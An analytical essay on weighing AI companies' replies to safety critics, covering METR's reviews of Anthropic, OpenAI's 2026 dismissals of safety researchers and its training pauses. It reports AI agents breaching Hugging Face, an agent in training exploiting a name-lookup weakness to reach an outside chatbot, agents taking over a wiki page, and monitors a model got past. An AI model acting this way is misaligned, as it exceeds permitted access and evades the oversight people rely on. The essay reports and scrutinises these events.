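The last row is the most debatable, because a share can reveal the total. Suppose a former employee says that a safety team had 2,000 chips. If the company replies that this was 2 per cent of its compute, anyone can work out that it had about 100,000 in total. But the company could avoid this by giving a range, or a figure from a year ago, when it probably had far fewer chips. OpenAI would also find it hard to argue that a share is too sensitive to reveal, since it announced one in 2023.

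### The New Yorker's request to OpenAI

The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Altman, which also gave the figure of 1 to 2 per cent for the Superalignment team's compute, describes how OpenAI closed several safety teams and then quotes Altman on the safety work that remains. He told Farrow and Marantz, "My vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff", but insisted that he still gave these matters priority. When they pressed him for specifics, he said, "We still will run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects."

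The reporters also asked to interview OpenAI researchers who worked on existential safety, which means preventing disasters that could kill everyone. An OpenAI representative asked what the reporters meant by the term and added, "That's not, like, a thing."

OpenAI had no obvious need to hide whether it employed such researchers. It could have offered an interview with one of them, with a press officer in the room, and refused questions about methods. Almost any work at an AI company could count as "safety-adjacent", and Altman didn't name a project, say who led it or give its size, though the reporters spoke to him more than a dozen times.

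The representative may only have been objecting to the term "existential safety." OpenAI usually talks about alignment and preparedness, and it had staff working on both, so it would be wrong to report that the company admitted having nobody on the problem. But the term was not obscure. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank whose safety principles Altman once endorsed, grades AI companies on existential safety and had given OpenAI and most of the others an F. If the representative knew the work by another name, they could have offered an interview with someone who did it.

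Altman reflected publicly on the investigation soon after it appeared, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, but no correction or fuller answer from OpenAI about this exchange has turned up. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes Altman as saying that his vibes "don't really fit", perhaps because someone translated the remark into German and back, so it is safer to quote the magazine. A reporter could fairly write that OpenAI identified no existential-safety researchers in the published exchange.

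The same test should apply to the accusers. The New Yorker did not name its sources for the compute figure, so readers can't question them. People who fear retaliation have a good reason to stay anonymous, but they can still give a figure, as these sources did.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders rarely get to compare what a company publishes with what it holds back. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, got that chance in 2026 when it checked a risk report from Anthropic. The report wasn't a reply to a former employee's claims about safety resources, but the case is relevant to such replies because Anthropic was asking the public to accept a conclusion that rested partly on unpublished evidence.

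Anthropic had released the report in August with some passages removed. One section dealt with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, after calling it "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR reviewed that section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review but did neither. The reviewers say they made only small changes in response to its comments and kept all their conclusions.

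Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if the models did misbehave. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

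Outside reviewers' reasons matter as much as their verdict. If a former employee said that Anthropic's monitoring team was too small, the company could truthfully reply that METR had agreed the risk was low. But a model that isn't capable of causing a catastrophe is low-risk even if the monitoring is poor, so the reply would not answer the allegation.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the details, since an account of how a model got past a monitor might help someone repeat it. Publishing how often monitoring had failed would usually be safer.

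Evidence that a company keeps private can weaken its case, as it did here. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar gap in another part of the report, about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement may have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about it.

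These two passages show that unpublished evidence can be favourable or unfavourable to a company, so it shouldn't count in the company's favour until someone independent has seen it. They don't show that Anthropic routinely hides bad news. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons had not run on its human feedback platforms for 11 months.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the criticism of its monitoring. Its statement on independent evaluators came out five days before the review, so it can't be a reply.

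### More access and more redactions

In that statement, Anthropic announced that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up the right to block publication.

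METR published a much deeper study on 5 November. Its staff held about 15 interviews at Anthropic and looked at internal data, including training compute and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

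Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, which it could have vetoed, and a great deal from the November study, probably because METR saw much more the second time. The number of redactions is a poor guide to a company's openness unless readers also know how much the reviewers saw. Knowing whether the reviewers may describe what is missing is more useful. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

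The November study also shows that a company can let outsiders see headcount and compute data without making the data public. METR used the data to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models, not how much it devoted to safety. But a company accused of denying resources to a safety team could ask a reviewer a narrower question, such as whether the team's share of compute fell between two dates, and let the reviewer publish the answer.

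### Substitutes for publication, in order of strength

A company that can't publish its evidence can support its claim in other ways. For a fact such as a headcount, sworn evidence is the strongest support, followed by the findings of an outside reviewer, a dated figure and the name of a responsible person. For a judgement, such as whether monitoring is good enough, an expert reviewer is usually more useful than a witness in court.

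Sworn evidence is strong because lying under oath is a crime, but getting it usually takes a lawsuit, which may last years, end in a settlement or leave the key documents under seal. Witnesses can also mislead without lying. In a bankruptcy hearing, the film producer Samuel Bronston was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one, and didn't mention that he had also had a personal account. The US Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction in 1973 because his answer was literally true. Sworn answers therefore need the same checks for claim substitution as press statements.

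An outside reviewer can look at secret material and tell the public what it shows. The weakness is that the company normally chooses the reviewer and decides what the reviewer sees. Anthropic chose METR, and paid it no money for the November study but gave it free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell use of their models.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It told the press it had about 35 staff, while Anthropic has thousands. SE Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time.

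These objections are serious, though payment alone would not settle whether a reviewer is independent. Listed companies pay their auditors, but the law requires those audits and sets rules on the auditors' independence, whereas METR's access depends on Anthropic's goodwill.

METR's record is the best evidence on the other side, because it has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the August report, the reviewers agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also doesn't seem to depend on free tokens to survive,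 since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Nobody yet knows whether METR would stand by a verdict that threatened a major launch, or whether Anthropic would keep it on as a reviewer if it did.

Outsiders can't properly judge a review unless the reviewers are free to publish their findings. After Altman's brief removal in 2023, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened, and in March 2024 it announced that he could stay as chief executive. The New Yorker reported that the lawyers briefed two directors orally and wrote no report, and that OpenAI put only about 800 words on its website. One of the directors, Bret Taylor, called the review "thorough and independent". It may have been, but outsiders have almost nothing to judge it by. The review was about Altman's removal, not safety resources, but a company could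 answer a complaint about resources in the same way.

Companies take a risk when they share secrets with reviewers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to some public AI models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. A company could reduce the risk by letting reviewers work only on the company's computers.

A dated figure is weaker because readers have to take the company's word for it, but employees who know the real number can contradict it. Anthropic's disclosure of a gap in its bioweapon filters is a good example. The Next Web reports that the gap ran from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Embarrassing figures like these are easier to believe than flattering ones. The main weakness is that the company decides what to count.

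Naming a responsible person proves the least. That person works for the company, may not be free to speak and may soon leave, as Achiam did within months of the closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team. But reporters can question a named person, and lawyers can call them as a witness.

Even with only a few hours to reply, a press office can often name the person in charge of the work, and perhaps give a rough figure for its size with a date. If the company offers neither, a reporter could write that it cited other safety work but did not say who led that work or how large it was.

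## Separate replies about the accuser from replies about the claim

Companies sometimes withhold evidence about their critics. In October 2026 OpenAI said that three safety researchers it had dismissed had mishandled sensitive information, but did not say what the information was. The researchers had also criticised the company, so readers had to work out whether the accusation was relevant to the criticism.

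### When facts about an accuser matter

Facts about an accuser matter to the extent that readers rely on the accuser's word. Suppose a former employee says her company refused most of her safety team's requests for chips, but she offers no documents. Readers need to know whether she saw the requests and the answers, whether she has a motive to distort what happened, and whether her earlier claims were right. If she publishes the emails refusing the requests, and the company accepts they are genuine, her motives and record hardly matter.

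A quick test is to imagine a stranger publishing the same claim with the same evidence. If the claim would be just as convincing, the accuser's circumstances are irrelevant. Arguments usually pass this test. For example, an argument that a testing method will miss dangerous behaviour is equally sound whoever makes it.

Misconduct hurts a former employee's credibility most when it involves dishonesty. If she invented test results, readers have a reason to doubt her other statements. An employee who sent real test results to an outsider without permission may deserve dismissal, but the leak isn't evidence that she gets facts wrong. By accusing her of it, the company also confirms that she had access to the results.

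### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed the Journal's report that the three had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI told the Journal that three people had left after breaking its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". The company did not identify the people, the information or the recipient. The Journal later named Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, citing anonymous sources.

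Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident, and that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny being the source of an article in The Information about OpenAI models that are harder to monitor. They say Korbak tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the Hugging Face investigation. They also say Balesni was working with people at other organisations on commitments to keep models monitorable, and that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material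 before sharing it.

According to the letter, Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but they failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The three also posted on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, orally but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang wrote that OpenAI gave her the executive's email as the reason. Balesni wrote that he believed the company had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI".

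OpenAI replied on X the next day. It said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*) and that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" (quoted in Welborn, 2026, *OpenAI Says Three Fired Safety Researchers Got The Boot*). It also denied retaliation, saying, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns."

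### Three questions that coverage ran together

Whether the three researchers broke rules, why OpenAI dismissed them and whether they are right about its priorities are separate questions. The headline of ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) implies that a disagreement about risk was the cause, which OpenAI denies. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) says OpenAI was "refuting" that claim, but the company had only denied it. Before anyone had reported what the information was, Greg Casar, a US congressman, said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers".

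| Question | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they break rules? | They violated "clear policies" | They kept to the company's norms and, they believe, to their jobs | The written policies at the time; records of what each person sent or opened |
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | For a breach of trust, not for "raising safety concerns or speaking out" | Balesni believes it was for putting safety first | Who decided, and when the investigation began; how OpenAI treated others who did the same |
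| Are they right about its priorities? | It agrees that models should stay monitorable and says it is investing in this | Models are getting harder to monitor, and outside auditors may lose access | Tests of successive models; staff and compute for this research; the auditors' contracts |

### Whether they broke rules

OpenAI's accusation against the three fired safety researchers is firm but contains almost nothing to check. A spokesperson told TechCrunch there was a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, but did not directly answer when asked which policies the three had violated, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

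The letter is more detailed, but some of its denials are qualified. The three say they do not "believe" they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs, and that Balesni respected the company's norms "as they stood at the time". Both statements could be true even if a written policy prohibited what he and Korbak shared. The three deny the leak to The Information outright, but OpenAI's published statements don't accuse them of it.

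Wang's case would probably be the easiest to settle. IT departments normally record requests, the mail system should show what she opened and when, and the executive should have her message. The other two cases would require comparing what each person sent with the rules in force that day. METR presumably has a copy of anything Korbak sent it. The same records would show whether the policies were "clear", as OpenAI says, or still "being developed in real time", according to the letter's account of the Hugging Face investigation.

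### Why OpenAI dismissed them

Even proof that the three broke a rule would not show why they lost their jobs, because a company can punish one employee for a breach and overlook the same breach by another. Lawyers in such disputes therefore look for colleagues who did the same thing and kept their jobs.

In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Huo (2026) reports that the three former employees say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken. That accusation comes from the posts on X. In their letter, which is more cautious, they warn that the dismissals are frightening colleagues.

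OpenAI's answer on this point meets the test for a real denial. But the company and the researchers may be describing the same act in different words. If Korbak told METR about a problem that OpenAI wanted to keep internal, he and the company could both sincerely disagree about whether he was raising a safety concern or mishandling information.

The timing fits either account. All three had called for slower development or raised safety concerns on X in September, and Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does". Those posts give OpenAI a possible motive, and they show that the researchers' criticism did not begin as revenge for losing their jobs. But METR had published its report on the Hugging Face breach in late August, so any problem with how Korbak handled that work might also have come to light in September.

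According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. OpenAI did not dismiss most of them, so calling for a slower pace was probably not enough on its own to get someone fired. This counts against the simplest version of the retaliation theory.

### Whether their criticism is right

The researchers' main technical worry is that monitorability is getting worse. Monitorability here means how well people can spot bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They quote a colleague, evidently Jakub Pachocki, who became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024, calling it "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Even if all three researchers had broken company rules, OpenAI's models would be no easier to monitor.

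OpenAI said it agreed on preserving monitorability and was investing significant resources in it, but gave no headcount or compute figure. The company's statements about a breach of trust don't help readers judge that claim.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end the work. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four organisations that would assess the company's safety work from inside.

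On 12 September, Altman promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted safety researchers who said the programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, was glad the programme existed but agreed that it fell far short (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). The fear about access was therefore partly justified, though no public evidence connects the narrower terms to the dismissals. No independent review of the dismissals had turned up by early December.

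### What an employer can fairly withhold

OpenAI had good reason to enforce confidentiality. A company can't run if each employee decides which secrets to share with outsiders, however well-meaning the outsiders are. Employers also say little about dismissals because former staff may sue for defamation or breach of privacy, and anything the company says may come up in court.

These reasons justify silence more than they justify what OpenAI did, which was to accuse three people publicly and withhold the details. An accusation of "a pattern of misconduct" can damage a researcher's career while giving the researcher nothing specific to answer. In OpenAI's defence, the Journal had already published the story and the three had given their own account, which silence would have left unanswered.

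Privacy is a weak reason for withholding facts that the person has already made public. Wang had described the email incident herself, so OpenAI could have said which parts of her account it disputed. It could also have given each of the three a written finding, with secrets removed, and permission to publish it. Readers would then have learned something from whether each person published the finding.

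### Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

OpenAI had been through a similar dispute two years earlier. In April 2024 The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had been on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* repeated that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman, and mentioned his ties to effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to the dangers of AI. These connections might suggest why OpenAI's leaders distrusted Aschenbrenner, but they don't show whether he leaked anything.

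Aschenbrenner told his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and had shared it with members of the board. He said the company gave him a warning and later told him the memo was a major reason for firing him. Mowshowitz introduced these details in *OpenAI #8* with the proviso "at least according to Leopold".

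He says the alleged leak was a planning document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. When he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they had not led to his departure. It also disagreed with many of his later claims, including those about its security. In both 2024 and 2026, OpenAI spoke well of the people it had dismissed, denied that their concerns were the reason, and did not say publicly what information they had mishandled. Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they removed the sensitive parts before sharing anything, so each dispute depends partly on who decides what counts as sensitive.

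The resemblance could mean that OpenAI punishes safety staff who talk to outsiders, or that it applies its confidentiality rules consistently. Knowing what happens to product staff who share similar material would help show which is true.

Part of Aschenbrenner's criticism could be checked without settling whether he leaked anything. The same Times article reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and that the company had not told the public. OpenAI replied that it had dealt with the incident and informed its board before Aschenbrenner joined. The break-in gives his worry about security some support, though it doesn't show how good the company's defences were a year later.

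### What accusers stand to gain

Accusers have interests too. Korbak, Wang and Balesni want to clear their names, so their statements are weaker evidence about their own conduct than about monitorability, where OpenAI partly agrees with them. Balesni was also a founding member of Apollo Research, one of the four organisations that OpenAI chose in November, so a call for more outside auditing could benefit his former colleagues. The letter mentions his history there, so readers could take it into account.

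A new job can give a critic a reason to exaggerate. Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, less than two weeks after he posted his thread. That is less of a concern for his claim that his team lacked compute, because about half a dozen people told Kahn much the same. Aschenbrenner was starting an investment firm focused on AGI when he gave his interview, and publicity was useful to him. His account of what OpenAI told him in private rests mainly on his word, so his interest in publicity is a stronger reason for caution.

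The shares a former employee owns can give them a reason to criticize a company or a reason not to. A former employee who still holds OpenAI stock loses money if their criticism hurts the company, which makes the criticism a little more credible. Someone with stock in a rival may gain from the criticism.

When a critic has hired a public relations firm, readers should also know who is paying, because it might be a rival or a campaign group. Robinson's criticism appeared in The Atlantic and on NPR, and a firm can arrange that sort of coverage, pick the date and sharpen the phrase that ends up in the headlines. But OpenAI's press office does the same work for the company, and publicity doesn't affect whether Robinson met a colleague with aviation safety experience during his three and a half years there.

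## Judge replies that concede the point or announce a change

Some replies agree with the critic. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the whole industry, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was "correct". Concessions like this still need checking.

A reader should first ask who is speaking, because an employee who agrees with a critic has not committed the company to anything. The reader should then check which of the critic's claims the speaker accepts, and whether anything measurable follows, such as more staff, more chips or a postponed launch.

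### What Coxon claimed

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. On 8 September he wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that AI developers "earnestly believe" the technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

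His view of the safety work was milder than those lines suggest. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) points out that the researcher called the work inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, not fake. The Straits Times' *They’re playing with our lives* (2026) reports that he considered Anthropic's efforts genuine, but thought no company could responsibly build superhuman AI without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

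Coxon was more explicit in an interview the day after his post. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of refusing a safety team chips, staff or time. He would have been a weak witness to such a refusal, since he worked on pretraining and had been there for four months. He forfeited his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they vested, and he still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticised in the same sentence as Anthropic.

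### What Hubinger accepted

Hubinger's answer on X began, "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but added that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligent AI and that the work was not clearly on track.

| Coxon's claim | Hubinger's closest words | Accepted? |
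|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | "Jacob is correct here"; more than 10 per cent "within the next decade" | Yes, but over a longer period |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Anthropic is "trying its best" | No |
| Both are racing to superintelligence | None | Not addressed |
| Safety work is inadequate to the pressure | No plan yet, and not clearly on track | Partly: he accepts that the problem is unsolved |
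| Companies should not make this decision alone | None | Not addressed |

The word "here" limits the concession. Hubinger repeats Coxon's phrase "earnestly believe", so he is probably agreeing with the sentence about what AI developers think, not with the whole resignation post. Even on that sentence, their dates differ. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, then about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036. Hubinger also called the risk from current models "low", according to The Straits Times.

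Hubinger's admission that there is no plan is more serious, and he is in a good position to know, but it is not an admission that Anthropic gives safety too few resources. It could have been true whether the company had doubled his budget the week before or halved it. Researchers may lack a plan because they have too few chips to test their ideas, which would be a resource problem in the ordinary sense. But they may also lack one because nobody has had the right idea, or because the models are improving faster than anyone can study them.

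A reporter who reached Hubinger could have asked whether his team had requested people or compute that year and been refused, and what it would do with twice as much. His answers might have supported or undermined Coxon's claim that safety resources were inadequate.

### What Anthropic said

Hubinger wrote "we", so his post is easy to mistake for a company statement. The AI-generated summary at the top of The Straits Times' article makes that mistake when it says Anthropic "admits that it lacks a clear plan". The article itself attributes the remark to Hubinger. One of the two colleagues who backed Coxon had stressed that he was not speaking for the company.

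Anthropic did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about Coxon, and no later official reply to him has turned up. Not long before the resignation, the company had said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", as Fortune noted. That statement describes its priorities but does not mention a plan for superintelligence.

Later that month Hubinger posted a statement more relevant to resources: "The speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe." Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that he was quoting an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about slowing frontier AI development. It isn't clear from the article whether the sentence is Hubinger's or Amodei's. This matters because Amodei can change how fast Anthropic trains its models and how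 many people it assigns to safety.

If the sentence does represent the view of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, he has conceded that safety work may soon fall behind. His proposed remedy is a slower pace, preferably across the industry. Coxon wanted much the same, so on this point they disagree mainly about whether Anthropic should keep going in the meantime.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

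Mills's article of 24 November covers a broader group of insiders. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates said that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

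In the replies Mills printed, neither company said that its staff were wrong or that few of them held this view. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow the pace of releases. The announced change is consistent with the staff's fears, and saying that the requirements "could" slow releases does not commit OpenAI to delaying anything.

Anthropic's spokesperson began, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson was responding to a proposal some insiders were discussing to reserve the most powerful models for use inside the companies. The remark leaves open whether the current ones are safe to release. The spokesperson also said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead", a concession much like Altman's in 2024 that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

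Anthropic added that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". A company could say that truthfully and never slow down. Anthropic had earlier made a stronger pledge, to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate if it paused alone. The spokesperson did give one past example, saying that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. This is the most useful part of either reply because it describes something that happened, though it would have been more useful with the model's name and the length of the delay.

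The allegation has gaps as well. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and some of the sources may not have worked at either. "Many employees" could mean 50 or 1,000. The fear about executives is a prediction. The main difficulty Mills describes is that researchers have not found a technical solution, which is different from a company refusing to pay for one. The lack of staffing figures in the replies is therefore weak evidence for any conclusion.

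### The Safety and Security Committee of 2024

A company can also respond by changing something. The change may have nothing to do with the resource the critic complained about, so that is worth checking first. It also matters whether outsiders can see the change working and whether it came before or after the criticism.

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike's thread. OpenAI (2024) named directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman to lead it. The committee could make recommendations to the full board and would first spend 90 days reviewing OpenAI's processes and safeguards. Altman would therefore help examine safety decisions at the company he ran. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, noted that his role might attract scrutiny given what Leike had just said.

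Leike had complained that his team was short of compute. The announcement did not answer that complaint, because it gave the committee no role in allocating compute. It was a modest response to his claim that safety processes had taken a backseat to products, since the committee could only make recommendations and the chief executive was one of its leaders.

The committee became stronger. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee of the board, led by Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Morris reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024) that Altman had left it. Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 Kolter led a panel of four with the authority to halt a release. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who had worked at the US government's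 Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined the committee in 2026.

The committee has also used its power. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had delayed model releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, treats the testimony as limited evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit parent is trying to do its oversight job. Someone who called the committee toothless in May 2024 would have been right at the time, but it later became more powerful. Outsiders had little way of knowing this until evidence of the delays came out in court.

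The committee still checks management rather than replacing it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. The power to stop a launch also doesn't give a safety team more people. A committee could hold back a model because its tests were unfinished without the team running them getting any larger.

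### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI sacrificed more with the measures it took in the second half of 2026. On 18 August it said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, of its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. OpenAI said the causes were its agents' breach of Hugging Face in July and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities.

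The August post contains a better concession than any of the general ones because it is specific. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not previously covered all the training runs and other work in which models used tools. It said it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models above a stated level of capability use tools, and it estimated how much compute the monitoring used.

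The same post is much vaguer about alignment research. It says OpenAI was "continuing to invest aggressively" but gives no headcount or share of compute. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) says in its summary that the company "shifted resources towards safety", which is fair for monitoring and security engineering, but the post doesn't show that alignment researchers got more chips. OpenAI also said it was moving safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, which suggests that the pause may have delayed some of that work too.

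A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how an agent in training exploited a weakness in the system that translates internet names into addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job.

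In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. On 20 September they apparently took far longer, though that expectation may not have applied if the system had classed the alert as less serious. OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do, this control would have saved very little time, because it works only after someone gives the order.

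OpenAI deserves credit for publishing enough detail for anyone to make this comparison, but it has not always been so open. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that the company had failed to disclose that another group of its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki.

### Safety cases and reviews before each stage

In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power rely on them. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it would be an overstatement to say that every run already had one.

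OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the wider system. OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access. A model must pass a safety review before staff can use it outside the research environment, and another before its public release. The company says it will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient. 日本時事新聞 reports that the internal advisory group may examine these decisions and that Kolter's committee oversees them. OpenAI's spokesperson was probably referring to this system when replying to Mills six days later.

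| Change | Resource affected | What outsiders can see | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee, May 2024 | Authority | Its members; few of its decisions | After Leike's thread |
| Training pause, announced August 2026 | Time, and compute for monitoring | OpenAI's own account | After the Hugging Face breach, before Coxon resigned |
| Training pause, September 2026 | Time | OpenAI's own account, with dates and times | After Coxon resigned, but prompted by a new incident |
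| Shelved model, September 2026 | Authority over a launch | That the launch did not happen | Before Robinson's essay |
| Reviews before each stage, November 2026 | Authority and testing | The rules, but not the reviews | After Robinson's essay, before Mills's article |

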